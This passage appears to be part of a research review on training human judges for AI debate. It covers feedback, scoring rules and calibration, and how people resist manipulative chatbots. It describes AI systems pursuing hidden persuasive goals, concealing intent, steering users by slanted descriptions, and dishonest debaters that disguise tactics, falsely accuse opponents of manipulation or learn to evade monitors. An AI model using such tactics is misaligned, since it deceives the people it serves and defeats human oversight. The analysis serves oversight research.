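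Consistent judges are not necessarily accurate. If a checklist has judges rate how much evidence each side presented, they may all reward padding, and a debater in training can learn to pad its arguments. In the reservoir debate, it would work better to have judges consider which facts would look different if the other side were right. That would direct them to the wet weeks and give no credit for repeating the rainfall figure. Researchers could compare the two checklists by having debaters practice against judges who use each one.

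### Does the skill carry over to new subjects?

Expertise in one subject often does not carry over to others. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Experts can also be misled within their own field. Physicians change their preferred treatment when the same results are presented as death rates instead of survival rates. In the detective debates, people who said they knew mystery stories well found the culprit 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who did not. The researchers tested many such comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance.

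Training in argument has produced better results, but only on some kinds of task. The students in the mapping seminar practised on philosophy papers and improved on LSAT questions, which suggests that they could analyse short arguments on other topics. Morewedge and colleagues tested players of *Missing* on six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game had taught. Players at first improved about equally on the taught and untaught forms, by 0.78 and 0.79 standard deviations, and they still showed improvement on both eight weeks later. Repeated testing could explain some of the improvement, but the gains were not confined to the examples in the game.

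Even extensive training seems to have limits. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which philosophers trained in logic reversed their preferences in the same way as other academics. *Easier Said Than Taught*, a review of critical thinking in higher education, concludes that students often apply what they learn in similar situations but rarely in new ones. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* reports that teaching critical thinking within a subject, with real problems and discussion, may work best. If so, judges may need some knowledge of a subject before they can tell which unstated premise to question.

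People often fail to use their training because nothing reminds them that it applies, as might have happened to many students in the racing exercise. This obstacle to transfer matters less in debate, because a judge always knows that the task is to evaluate arguments and can keep a blank map or a list of questions at hand.

Dishonest debaters pose a different problem, because they can look for arguments on which the training does not help. Nobody chose the LSAT questions or the racing exercise to defeat what the students had learned, so gains on those tasks show that average error can fall on unfamiliar material, but not that worst-case error falls too. A stronger test would train judges to map debates on several subjects, then let debaters practise against them on a subject new to the judges.

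## What do judges learn from practice with feedback?

A judge who maps arguments carefully may still not know how often their verdicts are wrong. Judges learn this through feedback training, which shows them the right answer after each case.

Practice with feedback helps only under certain conditions. The feedback has to come while the judge still remembers the reasons for the verdict, and it has to be correct, or the judge will learn to repeat mistakes. The practice cases also have to resemble later ones. Weather forecasters meet these conditions, since they find out the next day whether it rained, nobody disputes the answer, and next week's weather behaves much like this week's. Legal judges seldom get such prompt and undisputed answers.

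### Practice in the hidden-story debates

In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate judges received prompt, mostly correct feedback. Judges could not read the science-fiction stories being debated, but the researchers already had answers from people who had. Judges started out knowing almost nothing, with 91 per cent of their opening estimates between 45 and 55 per cent. They saw the right answer as soon as the debate ended, then wrote down why they thought they had been right or wrong. The 19 participants completed 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, about 22 verdicts each.

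The group also met regularly to review cases that had gone wrong. Much of the advice from these meetings concerned consultancy, where no opponent is there to expose a lie:

- Ask for plenty of evidence, including the sentences around a quotation.
- Describe the best case for the opposite answer and see whether the adviser can disprove it.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer, because an adviser who is asked for evidence in its favour can simply reply that there is none.
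- Don't trust advisers just because they engage with your questions.

Nobody can tell how much this practice contributed to the judges' 84 per cent accuracy in human debates, because there was no comparison group without feedback. Michael and colleagues gave feedback to everyone because they wanted to see debate played as well as people could manage. The review meetings began when participants already had a lot of experience with human debates. The researchers added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, when many judges already had months of practice. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, which could reflect practice, talent or luck.

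Later studies of human judges do not fill this gap. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, then withheld feedback so that they would not keep improving during the experiment. These judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, but there was no untrained group. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, each person judged a single debate, so could not practise. None of the three studies randomly assigned some judges to feedback and others to none.

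### Rewarding honest confidence

Judges in the hidden-story debates gave a probability for each answer instead of just naming a winner. This makes the feedback more informative if judges report what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks one side is 70 per cent likely to be right. If judges earned a reward equal to the probability they gave the right answer, this judge would do better by exaggerating. Reporting 70 per cent would earn 0.58 on average, while reporting 100 per cent would earn 0.70.

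Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. One such rule is the log score, ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The judge who believes 70 per cent can expect:

reporting 70 per cent: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61

reporting 90 per cent: 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.76

Scores are never above zero, so −0.61 is the better result. The judge who exaggerates gains a little when right and loses a lot when wrong. In general, someone who believes *q* but reports *r* gives up

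*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)]

on average. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when *r* equals *q*.

Michael and colleagues used logarithms to base 2, which multiplies every score by about 1.44 but does not change which report is best. They also subtracted 0.05 each time the judge asked for another round, since debaters with unlimited rounds could have quoted the whole story. For a judge who was 90 per cent confident, another round was worth the deduction if it raised that confidence by just two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early, perhaps because reading another round was tiring.

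Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies with human advisers, but their scores show that they were too confident in some wrong answers. They averaged −1.24 on the base-2 scale, compared with −0.89 in debates between people. A judge who reports 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the consultancy average by at most about 0.2. If the judges had reported 74 per cent every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty, so misplaced confidence must have lowered their average by at least another 0.2. Such mistakes are especially harmful in debate training. In this experiment a debater's score rose with the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, so a dishonest debater gained most when the judge was confidently wrong.

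### Calibration and knowing when a verdict is shaky

A judge is well calibrated if stated confidence matches accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure this, Michael and colleagues sorted final verdicts into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The gap was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Judges were too confident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95 per cent confident in a human debate, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

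In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, by contrast, human judges were underconfident. They could not report confidence above 95 per cent, the range where the earlier judges had done worst. Their confidence was also useful for filtering verdicts. In debates where judges asked no questions, discarding verdicts with confidence below 75 per cent left 65 per cent of the debated questions, and judges were right on 94 per cent of those.

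People learn calibration slowly from single verdicts. A calibrated judge who is 90 per cent confident in each of ten verdicts will get two or more of them wrong about a quarter of the time. Two errors in ten are therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, and a judge who responds by lowering all future confidence estimates may do worse. Trainers would do better to show judges their results over dozens of debates.

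Good calibration is also not enough to show which of a judge's verdicts to trust. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right in 70 per cent of debates. Ana reports 70 per cent confidence every time. Ben reports 90 per cent on half of the debates and is right in 90 per cent of those, then reports 50 per cent on the rest and is right in half of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's confidence separates his more reliable verdicts from his less reliable ones. His average log score is better, at −0.51 compared with −0.61 for Ana.

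Psychologists use meta-*d′*, an extension of the sensitivity measure *d′*, to measure how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that would produce the observed separation if confidence drew on all the information behind the answers. If it equals the person's actual *d′*, their confidence used all of that information. If it is half of *d′*, much of the information was lost. A judge who is ten points too confident on every verdict can still have a high meta-*d′*, so researchers need to measure calibration separately.

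One proposal for using meta-*d′* in debate is to have judges rate the truth of each claim, and their confidence in that rating, before they pick a winner, so a single debate would yield many judgements. But judges can rate every claim correctly and still be misled by padding or jargon, as in the reservoir debate. So researchers would also have to calculate meta-*d′* for the final verdicts, which would take many debates per judge.

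### Forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, the model for Irving and Askell's idea of superjudges, tested training from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers randomly assigned to a course lasting less than an hour with others who had no course. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise estimates as evidence came in, and to watch for common biases.

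Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than the control group's. The Brier score is another proper scoring rule, running from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who says that one of two outcomes is 75 per cent likely. If that outcome occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125.

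The gain is worth having but modest. A calibrated forecaster who gives the same confidence on every two-way question and has an average Brier score of 0.40 is right about 72 per cent of the time. Lowering that score by 6 to 11 per cent would raise accuracy to between 75 and 77 per cent. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that probability training had improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, so the benefit was not just greater confidence.

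These results don't show what feedback does alone, because forecasters in both groups could see their scores and rankings. The experiment measured what a lesson adds to feedback. Chang and colleagues also found that practice contributed to accuracy, largely independently of cognitive ability. But volunteers chose how many questions to answer, and those who answered the most may have been more accurate for other reasons. The tournament did not measure worst-case error, because nobody chose the events to fool the forecasters.

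### Lie detection

Research on lie detection is closer to debate in one respect, because someone is trying to mislead the person being trained. Across more than 200 studies, people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that had control groups. On average, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, so a typical trained person would outscore about 63 per cent of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and only 0.06 on truths. If trained people had simply become more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen, so they seem to have learned something real about lies. These averages do not show whether people's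 confidence became better calibrated.

Teaching people to look at what a speaker says produced bigger gains, while feedback had only small effects, as did lessons on body language and tone of voice. The stronger result for verbal content is encouraging for debate judges, who usually have only text to go on, but the weak result for feedback is discouraging. Feedback may have helped so little because learning whether a speaker lied doesn't tell the trainee which clue would have revealed the lie. In debate, the opponent's replies and a review of the transcript could supply that information.

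Trainees also need to learn clues that actually distinguish liars. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course were no better than the others at judging five videos. The test was coarse, with only five verdicts per person, but studies of debate judges could also use a bogus course as a control. This would show whether people improve merely because they have had a lesson and are paying more attention.

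### Learning to recognise AI-written text

The clearest test of feedback itself comes from a study in which people judged who wrote a text, rather than whether it was true. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to see the right answer after each pair or to get their results only at the end.

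Over 17 pairs of passages, people who got immediate feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, and those without it 55.4 per cent. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each trial; without it, people did not improve. Most people found the AI passages easier to read but wrongly expected the more readable passage to be the human one. Those with feedback improved partly by learning to rely less on this expectation.

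Feedback also made people more accurate and less often confidently wrong, without making them more confident overall. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Without feedback, people who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time, and with feedback this problem largely disappeared. However, the remaining link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant.

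As in debate, people compared two texts side by side. But every AI passage came from the same model with the same instructions, and people took no later test with a different model or without feedback. They may have learned how GPT-4o writes Czech, which would not help with another model.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a study of AI-written news, provides much weaker evidence. It collected 918 ratings from 154 people, who judged whether news items were genuine and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers interpret a change in ratings early in each session as learning, but the ratings shifted towards calling items human-written, whatever their source. This could be a shift in response bias, and the study had no control group to rule that out. People did not rate human and AI items significantly differently overall. Loth and colleagues also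 report from a larger analysis that people became worse at spotting fake news as a session went on, apparently because they were tired. If that happens to debate judges, long practice sessions could do more harm than good.

### When nobody can check the answer

All these trainers could tell people whether they had been right. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that, such as whether a complicated research plan written by an AI system contains a flaw that human experts would miss. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may not be available once a debate system is in use. Judges would have to practise on substitute questions whose answers someone can check.

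Trainers could hide information from the judge, as in the story debates, or choose specialist topics the judge has never studied. They could also hold debates about events that will happen within weeks, or wait for experts to investigate a question at length. The slower methods allow harder questions, but judges may have forgotten their reasoning by the time the answer is known.

Each method uses up questions quickly, because a judge who already knows the answer learns little from the debate. So Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. They warn that in other subjects, judges would become more familiar with the topic as they worked, and less like the outsiders that debate is supposed to help.

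Trainers can measure how often judges agree even on questions that nobody can check. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* chose its 21 judges partly by how often they agreed with one another and partly by the quality of their explanations, to avoid using the correct answers. But judges who share a weakness will also agree when a debater exploits it. If trainers used the majority verdict as feedback, they would teach the one judge who had seen through a manipulative argument to fall for it next time.

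### Lessons that stop working

Even correct feedback can teach judges habits that work only in practice debates. In the story debates, judges had to identify the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. Debaters who had read the stories considered about 10 per cent of these answers arguable and another 3 per cent wrong. Guessing what the question writer had in mind therefore helped judges, but this habit would be useless on questions that weren't written for a test.

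Judges may also come to depend on quotations. Debaters in the human debates revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, and that was usually enough for the judge to find the right answer. In a survey for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, 81 per cent of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. On some harder questions, the honest side may know the answer from a pattern across thousands of examples and have no short passage to quote. A judge who has learned to expect a decisive quotation could then favour a dishonest debater who quotes a passage out of context.

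The most obvious danger is that judges will learn to rely on quirks of the practice debaters. In the review meetings, participants found that AI debaters defending a wrong answer often gave away the right one when asked to summarise the whole story. Judges were right in 87 per cent of consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in 74 per cent of those in which it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that the training that makes such models helpful and honest may have made them bad at lying. Rewarding a debater for winning would tend to remove this weakness, and judges who had relied on it would lose their best clue.

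Human debaters also had tells. The dishonest side often took longer to write a speech, and judges could have improved their scores by noticing which speech arrived later, so the researchers showed them each pair of speeches only when both were ready.

What people learn from practice with feedback can be specific to the system they practiced on. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used an AI system's stated confidence to judge whether its answers were right, and they got feedback after every attempt. The experiment randomly assigned them to systems whose confidence was normal, too high, too low or reversed, meaning that high confidence was a sign of error. Every system was right half the time, so people could do better than chance only by learning its pattern. Someone who learned the reversed pattern and then moved to a normal system would trust the wrong answers.

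Calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose the side with more quotations is right in 80 per cent of practice debates. A judge who learns to choose that side and report 80 per cent confidence will be perfectly calibrated, with an average log score of −0.50. If dishonest debaters then start quoting more, and that side is right only 40 per cent of the time, the judge's average score falls to −1.05, which is worse than the −0.69 for answering 50 per cent every time. The judge would feel as certain as before, and without known answers, no feedback would reveal the change.

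Trainers can make such habits less rewarding by frequently changing the debaters, subjects and types of evidence during practice. Michael and colleagues also recommend training judges on questions that play on biases or contradict strong beliefs, which the story debates did not include. To test this training, researchers could adapt the design of Milička and colleagues by having two randomly assigned groups judge the same debates, with only one group seeing the answers. Both groups would then judge debates on new subjects without feedback, some with the same debaters and some with new ones. If the group that had seen the answers did better than the other only when the debaters were familiar, it had probably learned to read the debaters instead of their arguments.

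## Can people be trained to resist a persuasive AI?

Most of the training described so far prepared people for headlines, essays or exam questions, which can't adapt to the reader. Even Szabó and colleagues, who built an inoculation chatbot, tested people with a fixed essay. An AI that argues back is harder to resist, and researchers have only recently begun to test ways of preparing people for one.

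### How a conversation differs from a headline

A reader who thinks of a good objection to a false headline can dismiss the headline, but a chatbot can answer the objection, or concede it and try another argument. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) add in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that the chatbot can use whatever the person has revealed during the conversation.

A chatbot can also supply far more factual claims than a headline has room for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online studies of what makes such conversations persuasive. According to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), including many facts mattered more than model size or tailoring the message to the person. But the facts need not be true, and *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues,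 2026) notes that methods of making models more persuasive sometimes also made them less accurate. Judges may find this kind of persuasion especially hard to discount because their job is to look for facts.

Finally, a chatbot can mix manipulation with help. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trip-planning task, five of the chatbot's 15 replies were designed to manipulate and the other ten to give ordinary advice. Someone who distrusted every reply would have missed the good advice too.

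Akbulut and colleagues measured people's susceptibility to AI manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, sometimes with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. It changed people's beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by topic and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so the number of tactics in an argument is a poor measure of how dangerous the argument is.

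Experiments like these probably overstate AI's influence in daily life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, it slipped some of them arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. These participants' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that a single openly persuasive conversation produced. Debate is more like the open conversation because the judge reads sustained arguments about one question, so the larger figure may be more relevant.

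### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the role of a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a piece of text, then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose between pairs of answers to earn a reward. After each choice, they see their score change and read a short explanation. Some examples deal with persuasion. For instance, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can appeal to emotion or tailor a message to its reader.

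In December 2025, 274 US adults either played LLMimic or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "featured". The table shows how many people paid or chose a promoted hotel.

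| Scenario | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32% | 26% |
| Hotel booking | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

After adjusting for education and for experience with AI and persuasion, Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (odds ratio 0.58), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 65 per cent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the share of people persuaded fell by less, from 59 to 48 per cent. Without the adjustments, this difference has a *p*-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the three scenarios showed a significant effect by itself.

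It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference either. Players reported knowing more about how AI systems are trained, but were not significantly more confident that they could notice or prevent an AI's influence on their decisions.

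LLMimic reduced the share of people who gave to charity by about 7 percentage points and the share who gave money for no reason by about 6. Fan and colleagues class the charity appeal and the hotel booking as ethical persuasion, so a lower success rate in those two cases is not obviously an improvement. They acknowledge that LLMimic may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is honest or manipulative.

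The amounts people offered suggest a more favourable reading. People who donated to charity gave more after LLMimic than after the video, an average of $72 compared with $63, while those who paid the chatbot with no cause gave less, $43 compared with $61. Counting people who gave nothing, charity received about $50 per person after LLMimic and $47 after the video, while the chatbot with no cause received $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, and all the payments were imaginary.

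The untrained group also resisted more often than simulated victims had. OpenAI, which devised the no-cause scenario to test how well models manipulate other models, had reported success rates of up to 57 per cent. Only 32 per cent of Fan and colleagues' untrained participants paid. Researchers who use AI systems in place of human judges could therefore misjudge how much training people need.

### Warnings and labels

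Much shorter treatments can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some people that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed a political topic with a chatbot that usually argued against their existing view. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no clear extra benefit.

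The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests they did more than spread suspicion. But the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments could not show whether warned people judged any better.

A warning seems to work only if it tells people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. On a 100-point scale, views moved 12.6 points towards the policy without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim. Their views moved only 6.3 points, and they reported thinking of more counterarguments. The plain label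 probably failed because at least 98 per cent of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI.

Disclosure was less effective in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using a search page or a chatbot. Most didn't know that the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote as sponsored. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

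| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with orders to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce the steering, though the figures are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the warned group a few weeks after the unwarned one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

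Only 22 per cent of people who talked to the promoting chatbot without a warning reported any bias, although those who did could usually name the sponsored books. The chatbots seem to have steered people largely by underselling the alternatives. They added caveats to descriptions of other books or kept them short and flat, and both were better predictors than praise of whether someone chose a sponsored book. On average, sponsored books got 67 more words than the others.

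Warnings may have worked better in the political experiments because people could draw on views they already held. The shoppers had to rely mainly on the chatbot, since the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues suggest another reason: a label identifies a sponsored book but does not show how the chatbot's descriptions are slanted.

### Training beforehand or help during the conversation

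Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a tool that tries to point out a chatbot's manipulation as it happens. An animated dog sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an unbalanced comparison of two brands. The researchers randomly divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use a manipulative tactic at ten set points.

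Two of the groups received a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing but saw warnings during the conversation. One group could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
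| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

People could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the scripted tactics. There were no statistically significant differences between groups in flagging or in how much manipulation people later said they had seen.

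People who could dismiss the warnings were 18 percentage points less likely to follow a steered suggestion than the control group, who had no help. This was the only significant improvement over the control group. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, in which the chatbot praised the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissible warnings.

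These results do not establish that warnings during a conversation work better than a briefing. The briefed groups also followed suggestions less often than the control group, by about 12 points. That difference was not significant, but it might have been in a larger study. The dismissible warnings did not do significantly better than the briefings. Requiring people to type a reply added no measurable protection, perhaps because it distracted them from the conversation. The compliance figures cover only steered suggestions, so they cannot show whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice.

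DISARM, Smith and colleagues' tool, gives more detailed help. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the tool tags each reply that contains a manipulative tactic, and users can open the reply to see the relevant phrase, how it works and the hidden aim it may serve. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful belief, such as one in favour of risky ways of managing money.

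People with DISARM rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30 without the tool. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without it. They were also less willing to act on the advice, though the tool had a larger effect on how ethical or reliable they considered the chatbot. Even with the tool, about 40 per cent of people's messages went along with the conversation, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

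This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which a real monitor would not see. The chatbot wrote its tactic and hidden aim in that plan before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried an AI classifier that read only the conversation, its labels matched theirs little better than chance, and the two researchers' labels agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether DISARM would make people reject an honest adviser.

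### What carries over to a debate judge

All these experiments measured how far people moved towards the position the AI promoted. In a debate, that movement is a mistake only if the AI is defending the false answer. Suppose a judge initially favours the false answer by 10 points. The honest debater's case would move the judge 30 points towards the true answer, and the dishonest debater's case would move the judge 15 points back, so the judge would end up favouring the true answer by 5 points. If a warning about persuasive AI halved both effects, the judge would move only 7.5 points towards the true answer and would still favour the false one. Without the initial leaning, halving both effects would not change the verdict, as in the idealised debate described earlier.

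Telling judges about the debaters' aims is also unlikely to help much, because judges already know which answer each side defends and that both want to win. DISARM's highlighted phrases and explanations could still teach them something new, but Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so nobody knows how much the phrases and explanations contributed.

A debate judge is better protected than the shoppers in one respect, because if a debater describes the other answer in only two flat sentences, the opponent will describe it in full. The AI Watchdog results are weak evidence that this helps. People followed the steering only 29 per cent of the time when the chatbot compared two named options, against 60 to 77 per cent for the other tactics. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that naming both options made the slant easier to see. But the other tactics involved accepting or declining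 a single suggestion, so the comparison is rough.

Judges who do not choose the topic also lose the protection of personal experience. People using DISARM picked a subject they might plausibly ask a chatbot about, and in 12 per cent of their messages they objected that the advice did not fit their own circumstances or values. A judge deciding whether a research plan contains a flaw has no such experience to draw on, and depends on the opposing debater to raise objections. But the judge also has less of a personal stake for a debater to exploit. The chatbots in the LLMimic experiment tailored their messages to people's demographic details, which the organisers of a debate could withhold.

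Warnings during the debate could be adapted more directly. A monitor could mark padding, jargon or a fallacy while the judge reads, but it would have to be equally accurate about both sides. If it flagged the honest debater more often, it could push judges towards the false answer. Debaters could also point out each other's manipulation, though a dishonest one might make false accusations. Debaters who trained against a monitor might learn to avoid setting it off. Researchers could test the monitor on debates with known answers, counting both the right verdicts it overturns and the wrong ones it corrects.

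## Do attackers who adapt to trained people undo the gains?

The chatbots in these experiments could answer a person's objections, but they did not get to practise on people who had already taken the tutorial or seen the warnings. A debater in training does get that practice, because it learns from each verdict which arguments still win.

### How a debater can respond to trained judges

Suppose the judges in the reservoir debate have taken a course on padding, jargon and appeals to fear. An AI debater that keeps losing with jargon can switch to a tactic the course didn't cover. For example, it might present drought and sabotage as the only possible causes, then rule out sabotage. It doesn't need to understand the judges to make this switch, because its own training rewards whatever wins.

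The debater can also disguise a tactic by removing the signs that judges have learned to look for. For example, it could replace "evapotranspirative deficit" with "the seasonal water balance had shifted", which sounds plainer but explains the wet weeks no better. But disguise can weaken a tactic. Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbot steered fewer people towards sponsored books when it was told to hide its intent.

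Finally, the dishonest debater can exploit the training by accusing the honest debater of manipulation. It can point out, accurately, that the honest debater's frightening description of the seepage is an appeal to fear, which gives trained judges a reason to discount the best evidence in the debate.

Unfairly accusing the other side of manipulation is the most worrying response because it can leave judges worse off than if they had never trained. Debaters who switch or disguise tactics use arguments that would also have worked on untrained judges, so worst-case error should at most return to its old level, unless the course has made judges careless about what it left out. But the course makes accusations more persuasive. If training cut the success rate of the best ordinary tactic from 40 to 25 per cent but raised that of unfair accusations from 15 to 45 per cent, worst-case error would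 rise from 40 to 45 per cent, even though every tactic on the syllabus worked less well. Organisers could guard against this by requiring the accuser to show that the other side's conclusion no longer follows once the emotive language is removed.

### A game with two tactics

How well training works against an attacker who switches tactics depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose there are two tactics, A and B, and each judge has time to learn about only one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each tactic leads judges to the wrong answer.

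| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 40 | 40 |
| Judges trained on A | 10 | 40 |
| Judges trained on B | 40 | 20 |

If all the judges take the same course and the attacker knows which one, the attacker uses the tactic that course doesn't cover and still wins 40 per cent of the time. On a fixed test with equal numbers of both tactics, the same training would seem to work well, because error would fall to 25 per cent after training on A or 30 per cent after training on B.

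The organisers can do better by giving different judges different courses. Let a share *q* of the judges train on A and the rest on B, and keep secret who took which course. The attacker's success rates are then:

tactic A: 10*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 − 30*q*

tactic B: 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 20*q*

Training more judges on A makes A less effective and B more effective. Since the attacker will choose whichever works better, the organisers should make the two equally effective. That happens when *q* is 0.4, and either tactic then succeeds 28 per cent of the time.

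The attacker gains nothing by learning that 40 per cent of judges trained on A, but an attacker who knows which course each judge took can use B on the judges trained on A, and A on the rest, and will win 40 per cent of the time again. Organisers could therefore publish their courses, as long as they assign judges to them at random and do not tell debaters which judge they will face. The exact split matters less, because with half the judges on each course, the attacker would choose B and win 30 per cent of the time.

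Teaching every judge about both tactics would be better still. If the two lessons did not interfere with each other, the attacker's best result would be 20 per cent. Varied training is useful mainly when there are more tactics than one person can learn and remember. People largely lost the benefit of the six lessons in *Bad News* within nine days.

The game is too simple in several ways, most of which make the judges look safer than they are:

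- A debater can use both tactics in one speech. Judges trained on A may still fall for B, and the others for A, which could bring the success rate back to about 40 per cent. It would stay lower if spotting one tactic made judges read the rest more carefully.
- A judge's questions and past verdicts can reveal which course the judge took. In a debate with several rounds, a debater could try jargon first and change tactics if the judge objects.
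- An attacker may find a third tactic that neither course covers. If it works 40 per cent of the time, mixing the two courses gives no protection.

On the other hand, the game leaves out any transfer from one lesson to the other, and the opponent, who may expose either tactic. It also leaves out honest debaters who lose because a trained judge mistakes their arguments for manipulation.

### An attacker who has the same lessons

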